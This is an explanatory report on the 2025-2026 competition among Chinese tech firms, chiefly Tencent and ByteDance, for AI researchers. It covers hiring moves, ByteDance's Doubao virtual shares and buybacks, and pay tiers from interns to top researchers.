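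Tencent also had little time to train its own specialists. TechNode connected the hires to a plan to launch the next generation of the Hunyuan model in the second quarter of 2026, which left a few months at most. People from Seed had already done the work at a larger scale and knew which approaches had failed there. That knowledge may be the most useful thing a recruit can bring, since rivals rarely publish their failures.

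Headhunters quoted by 雷峰网 in September 2026 said Tencent had overtaken ByteDance in hiring people who build models. 智能涌现 came to a similar view that month, describing ByteDance as traditionally the most generous buyer of AI talent and Tencent as a major one since its hiring rush of the past year. Maimai's ranking seems to conflict with this, as it puts ByteDance ahead of Tencent for net inflow of AI staff. But Maimai counts everyone in AI jobs on its platform, including the many who build products or prepare data, so Tencent could easily lead in the small group who train models and trail in the total. Headhunters deal directly with that group, although they know only about the moves they hear of, and they earn their fees from a busy market.

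### Rank, teams and a line to the top

According to Seeking Alpha's digest, Tencent offered recruits higher pay than the rest of the industry, flexibility in their research and a chance to influence the team. It had positions to offer because it was demoting less experienced leaders. The scattered Hunyuan teams had also competed with each other and wasted resources, so a newcomer with authority could plausibly expect to change a lot.

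Such positions are hard to get elsewhere. Allen, the headhunter, told Ren that large companies are cutting layers of management, which leaves fewer senior posts and makes promotion harder. A researcher at ByteDance who is behind several colleagues in line for promotion can get a senior post sooner by moving. Feng Jiashi already led a team before moving to lead another, so the move brought a new field of work more than a higher rank.

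Pang Tianyu's case shows how quickly a recruit could start to build a team. Pang earned a doctorate at Tsinghua and then worked at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, mainly on making machine-learning systems robust against attack. On 29 January 2026, Pang announced the move to Hunyuan in a job advertisement on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Sun notes that Pang's account carried the labels "Tencent Hunyuan principal scientist" and "Tech Lead@Multimodal RL Team", and that Tencent had not officially announced the position. 任 reports that Pang left in November, after less than nine months.

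Reporting directly to a top executive is valuable because researchers need things that only senior managers can grant. An experiment may need thousands of chips that another department wants, or data that belongs to WeChat. Yao can ask Lau for these, whereas a researcher four levels down has to persuade each manager in between. ByteDance had used the same inducement to recruit Wu Yonghui, who reported to its chief executive from the start. Tian Yonglong, who worked with Yao at OpenAI, reports directly to him, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026).

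Tian's hiring suggests that researchers are also attracted by the chance to work with people they already know and respect. The Key Executives reports that Yao has helped Tencent recruit from ByteDance and Alibaba. Neither that report nor Yicai's shows that Yao approached Tian personally, but having a well-known scientist leading a team makes it easier to recruit another.

It is difficult to say how much any of this mattered compared with the money. The headhunters in 雷峰网's article say that pay alone doesn't explain why people move. They also blame a weak share price, which shrinks the value of equity, doubts about whether the company is serious about AI models, and long-serving staff who block newcomers. By the end of 2025 Tencent had taken steps on the last two. But better jobs usually come with better pay, which makes their effects hard to separate. One researcher told 智能涌现 about a friend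 who turned down Seed for another AI company that had offered both more money and a higher rank, and it isn't clear which of the two decided it.

### The end of the AI Lab

Tencent made room for the new structure by disbanding its AI Lab, which had done basic research in areas such as computer vision and language since 2016. It told staff of the decision in an internal notice on 20 March 2026. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that some of the lab's people moved to the language-model team under Yao. Only the centre for cooperation with universities survived. Jiang Jie, the vice-president who had overseen the lab, lost that role but kept others, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent revokes AI Lab* (2026).

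Under the notice, the head of the multimodal department was to report to Lu Shan, not Yao. Tencent put the department under Yao only in a merger that July, so when Pang joined to work on multimodal models, the job was outside the departments Yao ran.

Tencent closed a basic research lab three months after The Information's article and moved its staff to a team that had a model to ship, which seems at odds with the promise of flexible research. It did keep some exploratory work inside Hunyuan, where Pang's job in the multimodal department's Exploration Center concerned new reinforcement learning algorithms. Still, ByteDance's Seed Edge, which had no appraisals, might have been safer for researchers who wanted to be left alone for years, while Tencent's offer suited people who wanted their research to go into a product soon.

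### Graduates and interns

Tencent also tries to recruit people before its rivals do, and runs a scheme for top technical graduates called the Qingyun Plan. 智能涌现 compares another group of elite graduates, whom Tencent calls "大咖" ("big names"), with those in ByteDance's Top Seed and Alibaba's 阿里星 ("Ali Star") programmes. Each company has a few dozen such graduates, with packages of 5 million yuan or more.

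These schemes complement the offers to senior people. A new graduate has no unvested equity to lose, so Tencent doesn't have to make up for options granted by ByteDance. Hiring graduates is riskier, because they have usually not yet trained a large model. Internships reduce this risk by letting the company watch people work before offering them a permanent job.

In spring 2026 Tencent announced that it would take on more than 10,000 interns worldwide, with many more AI-related posts than before, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns*. ByteDance planned to hire more than 7,000, including over 4,800 for AI research and development, so Tencent may not have wanted more AI interns than ByteDance despite its larger total. Tencent also had no clear pay advantage, since doctoral interns in core areas could earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day at Tencent,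 ByteDance or Alibaba, according to 智能涌现.

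## What are Doubao shares, and how are they meant to keep researchers?

Doubao shares are virtual shares that ByteDance has granted to AI staff since October 2025. A virtual share is a company's promise to pay the holder an amount that depends on a set price. It normally gives no vote or ownership, and only the company will buy it back. The price of a Doubao share follows ByteDance's AI business, while that of an ordinary option follows the whole company, including TikTok and Douyin.

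This makes a large difference to people who build models. Suppose AI makes up 5% of ByteDance's value (an invented figure), and the AI business doubles while everything else stays the same. An ordinary share gains 5% and a Doubao share gains 100%. If the AI business loses half its value instead, the ordinary share falls by 2.5% and the Doubao share by 50%.

Four people familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that ByteDance had never before offered shares in a single unit, according to a summary on AI Directory, a website about AI tools.

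### The option grants of 2025

By September 2025 ByteDance was already giving Seed's staff extra equity. Deep News' *ByteDance's Seed Division Issues Million-Level Stock Options* (2025) reported that technical staff working on large language models would receive 90,000, 110,000 or 130,000 "ByteDance options" a month, depending on job level and performance. The options would vest monthly over about 18 months. ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment.

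These figures can't be numbers of options. ByteDance priced an ordinary option at about $200 that autumn, so 130,000 a month would have been worth $26 million, or $468 million over 18 months. At that rate, about 700 people would have received as many options over the 18 months as ByteDance has shares, judging by the price and valuation in its November 2026 buyback.

The figures are almost certainly in yuan. The top grant would then be worth 130,000 yuan a month, or fewer than 100 options, and 2.34 million yuan over the whole period. The lowest would total 1.62 million yuan. This also fits the article's remark that the total could reach "millions".

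Even the lowest grant would exceed the salary of someone earning 60,000 yuan a month. But the amount an employee would forfeit by leaving shrinks every month. Someone on the top rate who left after a year would lose only the last six instalments, worth 780,000 yuan, which a rival could easily replace.

Deep News also mentioned a separate scheme in which ByteDance granted core employees equity based on a $5 billion valuation of Seed, far below what the market expected. This was probably an early form of Doubao shares, though the article doesn't use that name. A low starting valuation is a form of pay because holders gain if the company later raises the valuation towards the market's.

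### Who holds the shares, and how they become cash

*消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026), a post on the Chinese blog 申妈的朋友圈, gives the fullest account of the scheme's origin. Seed began the "Doubao long-term incentive plan" in October 2025 as a pilot, which ByteDance might later extend to other teams that work closely with its models.

By August 2026 it had done so, according to *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026) by 大厂日爆, an online outlet that reports leaks from big technology companies. Most holders worked in Seed's model departments, such as pre-training and multimodal models, or on the main Doubao app in Flow. Some staff elsewhere whose work depended heavily on Seed's models also held the shares. *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (心月, 2026) reported that Seed offered them to some new graduates and interns too.

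An employee receives a grant at that day's share price, which was about $10 at the end of 2025. The shares then presumably vest, as ordinary options do, but the press has not reported a schedule. Some shares probably vested within six months, since ByteDance held its first buyback on 15 April 2026, at $13.08 (90.51 yuan) a share. Employees can sell twice a year, according to ITBear科技资讯's *豆包股价格再上调至14.85美元，增速超字节期权未来或频繁涨价* (2026).

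In May 2026 Seed let eligible employees take their year-end bonus in Doubao shares instead of cash. In August ByteDance also let them exchange some of the cash in their total package for the shares. 大厂日爆 reports that the limit was 20% for some staff at levels L2 and L3, and 25% or 30% for some at L3 and L4. If the limit applies to the whole package, someone on 2 million yuan a year with a 20% limit could take 400,000 yuan in Doubao shares. ByteDance also gave some people extra shares for free, worth about 5% of their package, or 100,000 yuan in this example.

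The evidence for the August changes is fairly good. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) had its own source for the new price, the larger grants and the right to exchange cash, though ByteDance did not answer its questions. Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, confirmed the same three points in a report carried by 东方财富网's *字节跳动上调豆包股价格近15%* (2026). Neither outlet gave the limits for each job level.

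Exchanging cash for shares ties an employee to ByteDance in a way that an extra grant doesn't, because the employee gives up money they would otherwise receive with their salary or bonus. ByteDance keeps that money, and the employee can get it back only when the company next buys shares. ByteDance also learns something about the employee's plans from the choice, since a researcher who expects to join Tencent soon would rather have the cash.

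The scheme may also cause friction. Employees elsewhere in the company had already written on internal forums that they envied Seed, and Deep News reported that they saw it as ByteDance's "golden department". Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026) mentions concerns that shares in one unit could divide staff, discourage teamwork and make people less willing to move within the company. For example, an engineer who moved from Seed to Douyin's recommendations team might give up future Doubao shares despite staying at ByteDance.

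### How fast the price has risen

ByteDance raised the price of Doubao shares three times between the end of 2025 and August 2026. As of early December, the August price was the latest reported.

| Date | Doubao share | Ordinary option |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $10 | $200.41 |
| April 2026 | $13.08 | $229.50 |
| June 2026 | $14.85 | $235.50, but reports conflict |
| End of August to early September 2026 | $17.02 | $241.35 |
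| October 2026 | No new price reported | $241.35 |

The June price of the ordinary option comes from 申妈的朋友圈. But in September ifeng described the rise to $241.35 as the second of 2026, after the one in April. If that is right, the price did not rise in June. The comparison between April and September is the same either way.

大厂日爆 wrote that the Doubao share was growing about twice as fast as the ordinary option. It compared the Doubao share's 30.1% rise between April and August with the option's 14.5% rise over an earlier and longer period, from October 2025 to April 2026. Between April and early September the option rose 5.2%, so the Doubao share grew almost six times as fast. Measured from late 2025, the Doubao share has gained about 70% and the option about 20%.

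For example, a bonus of 1 million yuan buys about 11,050 Doubao shares at the April price of 90.51 yuan.

- At the August price and April's exchange rate, the shares are worth about 1.30 million yuan, a gain of 30%.
- The same amount in ordinary equity, if each option is worth its full listed price, grows to about 1.05 million yuan.

The yuan strengthened over those months, reducing both gains for anyone paid in China. The conversions in IT之家's *字节今年第二次上调期权价格* (2026) imply a rate of about 6.74 yuan to the dollar, down from 6.92 at the April buyback. At the later rate, the Doubao shares are worth 1.27 million yuan and the ordinary equity 1.02 million.

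These are gains on paper. The employee could not sell at $17.02 until ByteDance held another buyback, and the price then could be different.

### Could staff buy the shares in May 2026?

The Financial Times reported on 26 May 2026 that ByteDance had given Seed employees worldwide the option that month to buy Doubao stock at $13 a unit, according to Benzinga. But a source cited by National Business Daily said that ByteDance had not opened any "subscription" for the shares and that eligible employees could only choose to receive their bonuses in them, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*.

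The second account is probably more accurate. The source was responding to market rumours of such a sale at $13, and 申妈的朋友圈 described the same choice about bonuses three weeks later. The Financial Times may have described the same offer more loosely, because an employee who takes shares instead of a 1 million yuan bonus has in effect bought them for 1 million yuan.

The difference mainly affects how much someone could invest. In a sale, an employee with savings could have bought as many shares as ByteDance allowed. Under the bonus rule, employees could invest no more than their bonus, so those with the best ratings could take the most shares.

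ByteDance had paid $13.08 a share in its own buyback a month earlier, so $13 was the going price, although AI Directory also describes the shares as discounted. They were a bargain only for people who thought ByteDance had set the buyback price too low.

Benzinga presents the offer as a response to Tencent, which had hired Xiao Xuefeng and Zhang Chi from Seed. That may explain why ByteDance made the offer in May, but the scheme dates from October 2025, two months before The Information reported Tencent's offers of double pay. ByteDance may have been losing researchers by then, or it may have wanted to act before it started losing them.

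### What the October buyback asks of staff

Most ByteDance employees hold only ordinary options, but AI staff may hold both kinds of equity. The October 2026 letter limited sales of performance options and also set limits for other ordinary options, according to ifeng. ByteDance offered $241.35 a share before tax.

The rules are strictest for options in a hiring package. When an instalment vests, the employee may offer to sell half of it, and another 10% for each full year after that. For example, a new recruit receives 1,000 such options, which vest in five yearly instalments of 200. If ByteDance holds a buyback every year, the recruit can sell them at this pace:

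| Years after the grant | Options vested | Options the employee could have sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 220 |
| 3 | 600 | 360 |
| 4 | 800 | 520 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who resigns after three years forfeits the 400 options that have not vested, worth $96,540 at the October price. Another 240, worth $57,924, have vested, but the employee can't sell them yet. What happens to them depends on how ByteDance treats people who leave.

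The Information reported that in an earlier buyback ByteDance paid employees about $181 a share and former employees about $154, or 15% less. A similar discount in October 2026 would have cut the price for former employees to about $205, and the value of those 240 options by almost $8,700. ifeng's headline says that former employees would get the full price this time, but the article limits this to people who had left recently because of changes to the business. Someone who resigned to join Tencent would not obviously qualify.

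Employees may sell options granted as a bonus sooner, half of them one year after they first vest and all of them after two years. ByteDance said the buyback was voluntary and meant to give cash to employees who needed it. The limits on sales give employees a reason to stay, because years after their equity vests they still hold it and only ByteDance will buy it.

Doubao shares have a buyback system similar to the one for ordinary options, according to 申妈的朋友圈. Whether the same yearly limits apply is unclear.

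### The letter to shareholders

In November 2026 ByteDance wrote to its shareholders about a buyback for investors, separate from the one for staff. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*, citing the letter and a person familiar with the plans, reported that the company would buy back up to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $400 billion, 20% more than a year before. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Dunya News' *TikTok-owner ByteDance plans buyback at $400 billion valuation* (2026). But the letter's price, $241.35 a share, matched that of the staff buyback a month earlier, which makes the report more credible.

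According to Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Στα 400 δισ. δολάρια η αποτίμηση της ByteDance*, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance intended to give its AI staff 300 million shares whose value would depend on the performance of the AI business. Bloomberg also reported that the company proposed to extend its deadline for listing on a stock exchange by four years, to 11 December 2030. If it missed the deadline, outside shareholders would gain the right to sell their stakes back to ByteDance. A ByteDance spokesperson declined to comment.

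The 300 million shares are very unlikely to be ordinary ByteDance shares, because at $241.35 each they would be worth about $72 billion, or 18% of the company. They seem more likely to be Doubao shares, since they are linked to the AI business and would be worth $5.1 billion at the August price of a Doubao share.

Divided equally among Seed's roughly 1,000 people, the shares would still come to $5.1 million per person. The real average will be lower, because staff outside Seed also hold the shares and ByteDance may keep many for future recruits. It is unknown how many years ByteDance will take to hand them out.

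The longer deadline is less welcome to staff, who might now have to wait until the end of 2030 to sell their ordinary shares on an exchange.

### A price without a market

ByteDance sets the price of Doubao shares and is their only buyer. It has an incentive to raise the price to encourage researchers to stay, but also to keep it low so that buybacks are cheaper. Raising the price costs ByteDance little as long as few people can sell. None of the reports on the April buyback include how many shares it bought.

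The value of ordinary options can be checked at least roughly, because investors sometimes trade ByteDance shares privately. In June 2026, *豆包的下一步是拆分吗？*, from TMTPost's Chinese edition, 钛媒体, cited market reports that such trades valued the company at $550 billion. Five months later, ByteDance valued itself at $400 billion, which 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购* described as the official "current price". If the private trades reflected the company's value, ByteDance was buying equity from its employees for less than it was worth.

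Nobody trades Doubao shares, so no such comparison is possible. Even the implied value of the AI business is uncertain, because the total number of shares is not public. If the $10 price at the end of 2025 matched the $5 billion valuation that Deep News had reported, there would be 500 million shares, and the August price would value the business at about $8.5 billion. Another 300 million shares would increase the total by 60%. Each share would represent a smaller part of the business, so its price should fall unless the business had grown enough to compensate. ByteDance could still announce a higher price, and holders could not check it.

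The AI business's results don't determine what the price should be either. Benzinga attributes the rise up to May to better models and faster growth in their sales through ByteDance's cloud service. 钛媒体, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that the Doubao app earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026 and cost an estimated tens of millions of yuan a day to run. Both can be true, but an investor would have to decide how much the cloud sales are worth and how long the losses might last, and employees can't see how ByteDance made that judgement.

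Outside investment could provide a real test. In May 2026, Kuaishou, which runs a rival short-video app, was considering it for Kling, its video-generation business. 钛媒体 suggested that Doubao shares might prepare for a similar separation at ByteDance, but it cited no such plan from the company.

ByteDance sets the price of Doubao shares and can also lower it. The Information reported an earlier employee buyback at a valuation 26% lower. If the price of Doubao shares fell by a similar proportion, from $17.02 to about $12.60, the employee who took a 1 million yuan bonus in shares at the April price would have about 963,000 yuan at a constant exchange rate, and no other buyer for the shares.

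## How much are AI researchers in China offered, and who gets it?

Chinese companies promise AI researchers much of their pay in equity, so most pay figures depend on a guess about a share price. In September 2026, 智能涌现, a publication of the technology news site 36Kr, gave the most detailed account of who gets how much, describing five tiers.

| Who | Pay, including equity | How many people |
|---|---|---|
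| The most sought-after researchers | About 100 million yuan a year or more | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | More than 10 million yuan a year | About 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more | A few dozen at each company |
| Ordinary algorithm researchers | 2–3 million yuan a year | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns on core work | 5,000–6,000 yuan a day | No estimate |

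Algorithm researchers design and train models. At about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, even the ordinary ones earn roughly $300,000 to $440,000 a year.

The figures come from recruiters and staff, not from contracts or company accounts. One headhunter supplied the estimate of 10 to 20 people. An employee of a large company said an ordinary researcher would now accept no less than 2 million yuan, up from 1 million the year before. 智能涌现 gives no source for the top tier.

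Pay rose fast enough to surprise people in the industry. About a year earlier, a researcher born in 1998 left for a large company, and former colleagues guessed at a 50% raise, which they thought was bold. The researcher's pay had tripled from 1 million yuan to 3 million. Two years before the article, doctoral interns earned an average of 10,000 yuan a month. Doctoral interns on core work now earn that in two days.

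### What new graduates get

The figure for top graduates is the best supported, because Liu Zhiyuan, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University, confirmed it under his own name. He told 杨 (2026), in *毕业年薪百万，大厂抢人大战*, that people finishing doctorates on large models in his group could get more than 6 million yuan a year, and those with master's degrees more than 1 million. Liu also co-founded an AI company, so he knows the market as an employer. But his laboratory had only 14 graduates in summer 2026, four of whom went to ByteDance.

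杨 also cites LatePost's figures for Top Seed, ByteDance's programme for elite graduates, which paid about 1.5 million yuan in 2024, 3–5 million in 2025 and more than 6 million for some core posts in 2026. In 虎嗅's *2026年AI创投圈人才争夺战* (2026), an adviser on start-up deals said that in April packages for computer science doctorates from the best universities had risen from 3 million to 5 million yuan, and that a month later exceptional candidates could get 7 million.

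These are the best offers, and most elite graduates get less. According to *清华博士生被劝弃学入职* (饶, 2026), the average package in the big companies' talent programmes rose from 1–2 million yuan in 2025 to 2–3 million in 2026. That is about half what 智能涌现 reports for top graduates. The most likely explanation is that the programmes also hire people working on less fashionable subjects, whose offers rarely make the news.

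Most graduates who go into AI never enter such a programme. Nie Wei, a recruiter who specialises in AI, gave 饶 the usual yearly pay by degree:

- 200,000 to 300,000 yuan with a bachelor's degree;
- 300,000 to 500,000 yuan with a master's;
- 600,000 to 800,000 yuan with a doctorate and a relevant internship.

A doctoral graduate on 6 million yuan therefore earns at least seven times as much as another doctoral graduate with relevant experience. Nie added that about 2% reach 10 million yuan, but it isn't clear which group this is a percentage of. If Nie meant all AI graduates in China, the number earning that much would far exceed the other estimates, so the 2% probably refers to those in the elite programmes.

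High starting pay also means that new hires can earn more than experienced colleagues. Another recruiter told 饶 that a new doctoral graduate might get about twice as much as someone with a similar academic background and two or three years of work experience. The more experienced employee can catch up by changing jobs, which makes it easier for rivals to recruit them.

### From 10 million yuan to 20 million

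The 10-million tier existed before the pay rises of December 2025. A year earlier, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Tongyi models, for a reported eight figures a year. According to TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024), this was several times Zhou's previous pay, and more than ten colleagues were reportedly moving too.

An "eight-figure" package could be anywhere from 10 million to just under 100 million yuan. The Chinese phrase 千万级 ("at the ten-million level") is just as imprecise. Reports use it to describe the pay of Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher hired by the phone maker Xiaomi to lead its AI model work, so readers can't tell from these reports whether Luo or Zhou earns more.

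More people seem able to get such sums now than in 2024. Allen, the headhunter who recalled a large company offering triple pay late in 2025, told 任 about an earlier placement in which a leading model start-up hired someone from a large company for 4 million yuan a year, which was high at the time. Triple that would be 12 million. After the triple offers, Allen said, one leading start-up raised its core staff's pay to the 10-million-yuan level to keep them.

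By November 2026, according to Allen, many core members of the teams at Seed, DeepSeek and Kimi (a model from the start-up Moonshot AI) could reach 10 million yuan in cash and options within three to five years of graduating. That sounds like more people than the 10 to 20 per company that the other headhunter estimated two months earlier. Both estimates could still be right if the core teams are small, or if Allen, who works mainly with the best-paid candidates, is using "many" loosely.

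Allen also gave the highest going rate, 20 million yuan a year. If a core DeepSeek researcher started looking for a job, Allen said, a company that wouldn't pay that much would lose the researcher to one that would. 任's headline called this "顶薪2000万" ("top pay of 20 million"), but the figure is one recruiter's estimate of what a rival would bid, and nobody is known to receive it.

The price is so high partly because few DeepSeek researchers leave. The company's report on its V4 model lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left, according to 万 (2026) in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*. That is about 3%. A company that wants DeepSeek's experience has to bid for the few who leave or persuade someone who is content there to move.

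Allen described the ideal candidate for premium pay as someone from a famous university who went straight to a leading AI team, worked on a project from its beginning and has three to five years' experience. Allen said employers used to make offers to candidates who rated 60 or 70 out of 100, but now want only those who rate 80 or 90.

Even good candidates don't usually double their pay by changing jobs. Nie told 饶 that a rise of more than 50% was already large for a top candidate, and that people from other good universities typically got about 30%. But an insider at one large developer told 智能涌现 that anyone it hired away from ByteDance's data teams could get double their current pay. Such offers, like those reported at Tencent, seem to be for people a company has picked out by name or by their exact post.

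### Guo Daya's disputed package

The best-known candidate for the 100-million tier is Guo Daya, who left DeepSeek for Seed in 2026. Guo earned a doctorate in a joint program run by Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft's research arm, joined DeepSeek in 2023, and was first author on its DeepSeek-Coder papers, about models that write software.

Guo also helped develop GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model to reason. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the training makes answers like the first two more likely. GRPO saves computing power because it doesn't need the second model that earlier methods usually used to estimate how well the model being trained should score. According to one graduate, interviewers ask candidates how GRPO differs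 from an older method, PPO.

LatePost, citing unnamed sources, reported that Guo's total compensation could reach an average of 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) repeated the figure and the condition on 16 April. Other reports omitted the condition and described the sum as an annual salary of nearly 100 million yuan.

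Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, ByteDance's business in China, denied it the same day. According to Yicai Global (2026), Li said that Guo had no special conditions and that everyone who joins Seed has the same pay structure of cash, ByteDance options and Doubao options, which vest over four years.

Li did not say how much Guo would get. A standard structure sets the kinds of pay and the vesting schedule but allows almost any amount, since ByteDance can grant one person 100 times as many options as another. Li also denied an annual *salary*, whereas LatePost had described total compensation. The denial is therefore good evidence against a special contract and 100 million yuan in cash, but weaker evidence against a package that might eventually be worth that much. Still, Hua (2026) reports in *Zhang Yiming, faithful, expressive, and elegant* that Li called the story inaccurate,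 which suggests Li objected to more than the word "salary".

The sum is at least possible: it would be an extraordinary grant, but ByteDance could afford it. An average of 100 million yuan a year for four years comes to 400 million yuan. If ByteDance paid all of it in Doubao shares at the April buyback price of 90.51 yuan, Guo would receive about 4.4 million shares. That is 1.5% of the 300 million shares that the company reportedly intends to give its AI staff, and about 15 times what each of Seed's 1,000 people would get if those shares were divided equally among them.

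LatePost's sources had little basis for valuing those options, because ByteDance had held its first buyback of Doubao shares only on 15 April, the day before Wang's report. To see how much the choice of price matters, suppose a researcher gets 5 million yuan a year in cash, plus Doubao shares that vest over four years and are worth 190 million yuan at the April price.

| How somebody might describe the contract | Amount |
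|---|---|
| Cash only | 5 million yuan a year |
| Average if the share price halves | 28.8 million yuan a year |
| Average at the April price | 52.5 million yuan a year |
| Average at the August price | 66.8 million yuan a year |
| Average if the share price doubles | 100 million yuan a year |
| Four-year total at the April price | 210 million yuan |

All six descriptions are accurate, so an optimistic source and a company spokesperson could disagree about such a contract without either of them lying.

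Li said the equity vests over four years, but ByteDance told staff in an October 2026 letter that the options in a hiring package vest over about five. Over five years, the equity in the example comes to 38 million yuan a year instead of 47.5 million, and the average package at the April price falls from 52.5 million to 43 million.

ByteDance now calculates its mid-year award on salary and equity together, so a large equity grant also raises the award for highly rated staff. A researcher comparing offers would therefore have to guess their future ratings as well as future share prices.

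Tencent had also disputed a rumour of equally high pay for Yao Shunyu. The companies have therefore denied the rumours about the only two people these reports name in the top tier. The tier may still exist, because companies have good reason to play down such pay in front of their other staff, but it is much less certain than the tiers for graduates and ordinary researchers.

Guo may not have chosen the highest bid. According to Hua's retelling of a LatePost report, Guo had been considering leaving DeepSeek since October 2025, partly because it gave agents low priority. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all approached Guo, and Alibaba offered to put Guo in charge of the later stage of model training. Guo picked ByteDance because its research plans were a better match.

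Two graduates who spoke to 饶 also chose work that suited them over better-paid offers, one of them after receiving 11 offers. Someone with several offers worth millions can easily afford to take a lower-paid one.

### The ordinary market

Most AI jobs pay far less than this. Employers advertising AI jobs on the professional network Maimai in January and February 2026 offered an average of 60,738 yuan ($8,788) a month. That was about 26% more than the average for what Maimai calls the new economy, which includes internet services and cloud computing, according to CnTechPost's *China tech giants spark fierce AI talent war with massive hiring drives* (2026). Over twelve months, the AI average comes to about 730,000 yuan, well under half of what an ordinary model researcher gets in the 36Kr tiers.

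Even this average is more than an ordinary worker is likely to earn. Maimai covers professional jobs at technology companies, many of them for experienced people, and employers sometimes advertise more than they pay. Nie's figure for the usual pay of someone with a bachelor's degree works out to only 17,000 to 25,000 yuan a month.

Average pay barely changed while pay at the top multiplied. According to Caixin's *China’s AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025), the average was 61,764 yuan in the first ten months of 2025 and had stayed above 60,000 yuan for three years in a row. The early 2026 figure was almost 2% lower. Part of the reason may be that non-technical work, such as product management, marketing, law and finance, grew from 12% of AI posts in 2024 to 17% in 2025.

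Maimai's figures and 36Kr's tiers are also hard to compare because Maimai counts monthly pay and 36Kr counts total packages. 杨 reports that AI scientists and technical leads on Maimai average 132,800 yuan a month, or about 1.6 million a year, which is less than 36Kr's range for ordinary researchers. But if equity is more than half the pay of core technical staff, as one recruiter estimated, someone with a salary of 1.6 million yuan has a total package of over 3.2 million.

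The gap is just as wide among interns. ByteDance pays interns in research, development and product work up to 500 yuan a day, and other interns between 100 and a little over 400, according to Yicai Global. A doctoral intern on its core models can earn ten times as much as the best paid of these. At 6,000 yuan a day, such an intern would earn 132,000 yuan for 22 days' work, almost exactly Maimai's average monthly pay for scientists and technical leads, although interns do not normally get equity.

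One doctoral student, whom 杨 calls Zhou Tianming, moved between the two groups. In 2024, Zhou earned about 350 yuan a day as an intern working on self-driving cars. After Zhou switched to large models, the rate rose from 400 to 1,000 yuan a day in 2025. Zhou expected 2,000 yuan a day, or more than 40,000 a month, at another company in the second half of 2026, but still felt behind. A fellow student abroad had found a peripheral job on a foundation-model team, which builds the general models that other products use, for 3.5 million yuan a year.

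### How can there be too many applicants and too few researchers?

In 2025 the Chinese job site Maimai counted more applicants than AI jobs for the first time. Caixin reports that AI posts rose by nearly 544% in the first ten months of the year from the same period of 2024, while applications rose by nearly 672%, so applications per post increased by about a fifth. Zhaopin, another job site, recorded a rise of only 11% in AI-related hiring in the third quarter. The two sites have different users and may not count the same jobs, but a gap that large suggests that some of the growth on Maimai came from employers relabelling existing work as "AI".

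饶 cites a report by the recruitment firm 翰德 (Hudson) that found the opposite, with only one candidate for every two AI jobs. The contradiction probably comes from different definitions of a candidate, since far more people can apply for an AI job than can do it well.

The shortage is clearer in narrow fields. According to 杨's description of Maimai's spring report, there were 0.26 candidates per post for specialists in the computing systems behind AI, or about four posts for each candidate. Nie said that a company with 100 openings in training infrastructure might find suitable people for only ten.

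Employers can have more applicants than jobs and still find too few specialists. In a hypothetical case, they advertise 1,000 AI jobs, 40 of which require experience with very large training systems, and receive 1,100 applicants, only ten of whom have that experience.

- Across the whole market, there are 1.1 applicants per job, so employers can be choosy and have little reason to raise pay.
- For the 40 specialist jobs, there is one candidate for every four posts. Each of the ten can collect several offers and play them off against each other.

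The other 1,090 applicants don't lower the specialists' pay, because an employer who needs someone to keep thousands of chips working together can't hire five people without that skill instead. The specialists' pay also has little effect on the average. If it rose from 1 million yuan a year to 3 million, the average across about 1,000 jobs would rise by only 20,000 yuan, less than 3% of Maimai's figure.

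Maimai's averages may not include these people's job offers or pay. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that a search on a recruitment site finds thousands of ordinary programmers but fewer than ten people, sometimes fewer than five, who work on large models. Recruiters find the rest through research papers, conferences and acquaintances.

High pay at the top may also worsen the glut of applicants. News of packages worth millions draws people into the field within months, but most lack the experience that employers want and that few companies can provide. Liu told Yang that more of his undergraduates were hesitating over a doctorate because they feared the boom would end before they finished. If many of them go straight to work, they will add to the applicants now and reduce the number of trained researchers later.

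Liu nevertheless expects the shortage to ease as universities open AI schools and admit more graduate students. Nie, who has seen similar bidding for chip engineers and self-driving specialists, also thinks pay could fall once the market calms down. In those earlier booms, Nie recalled, one company would offer 600,000 yuan to somebody earning 300,000, and the next would offer 900,000. One graduate who spoke to Rao was more hopeful, expecting large models to stay in demand for the next three years. Even if the number of jobs then shrank a little, he thought, people who had held core posts would still command a premium when they moved to other fields.

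### Other employers in China

Other companies also raised pay that winter, though not always for AI staff. The online retailer JD.com announced on 25 December 2025 that it would spend over 70% more on year-end bonuses, about twice ByteDance's percentage increase. Wallstreetcn reports that 92% of JD.com's employees were to receive a full bonus or more. In departments that had moved to 19 months' pay a year, employees rated B+ got a bonus of seven months' salary, those rated A got nine months' and those rated A+ got ten.

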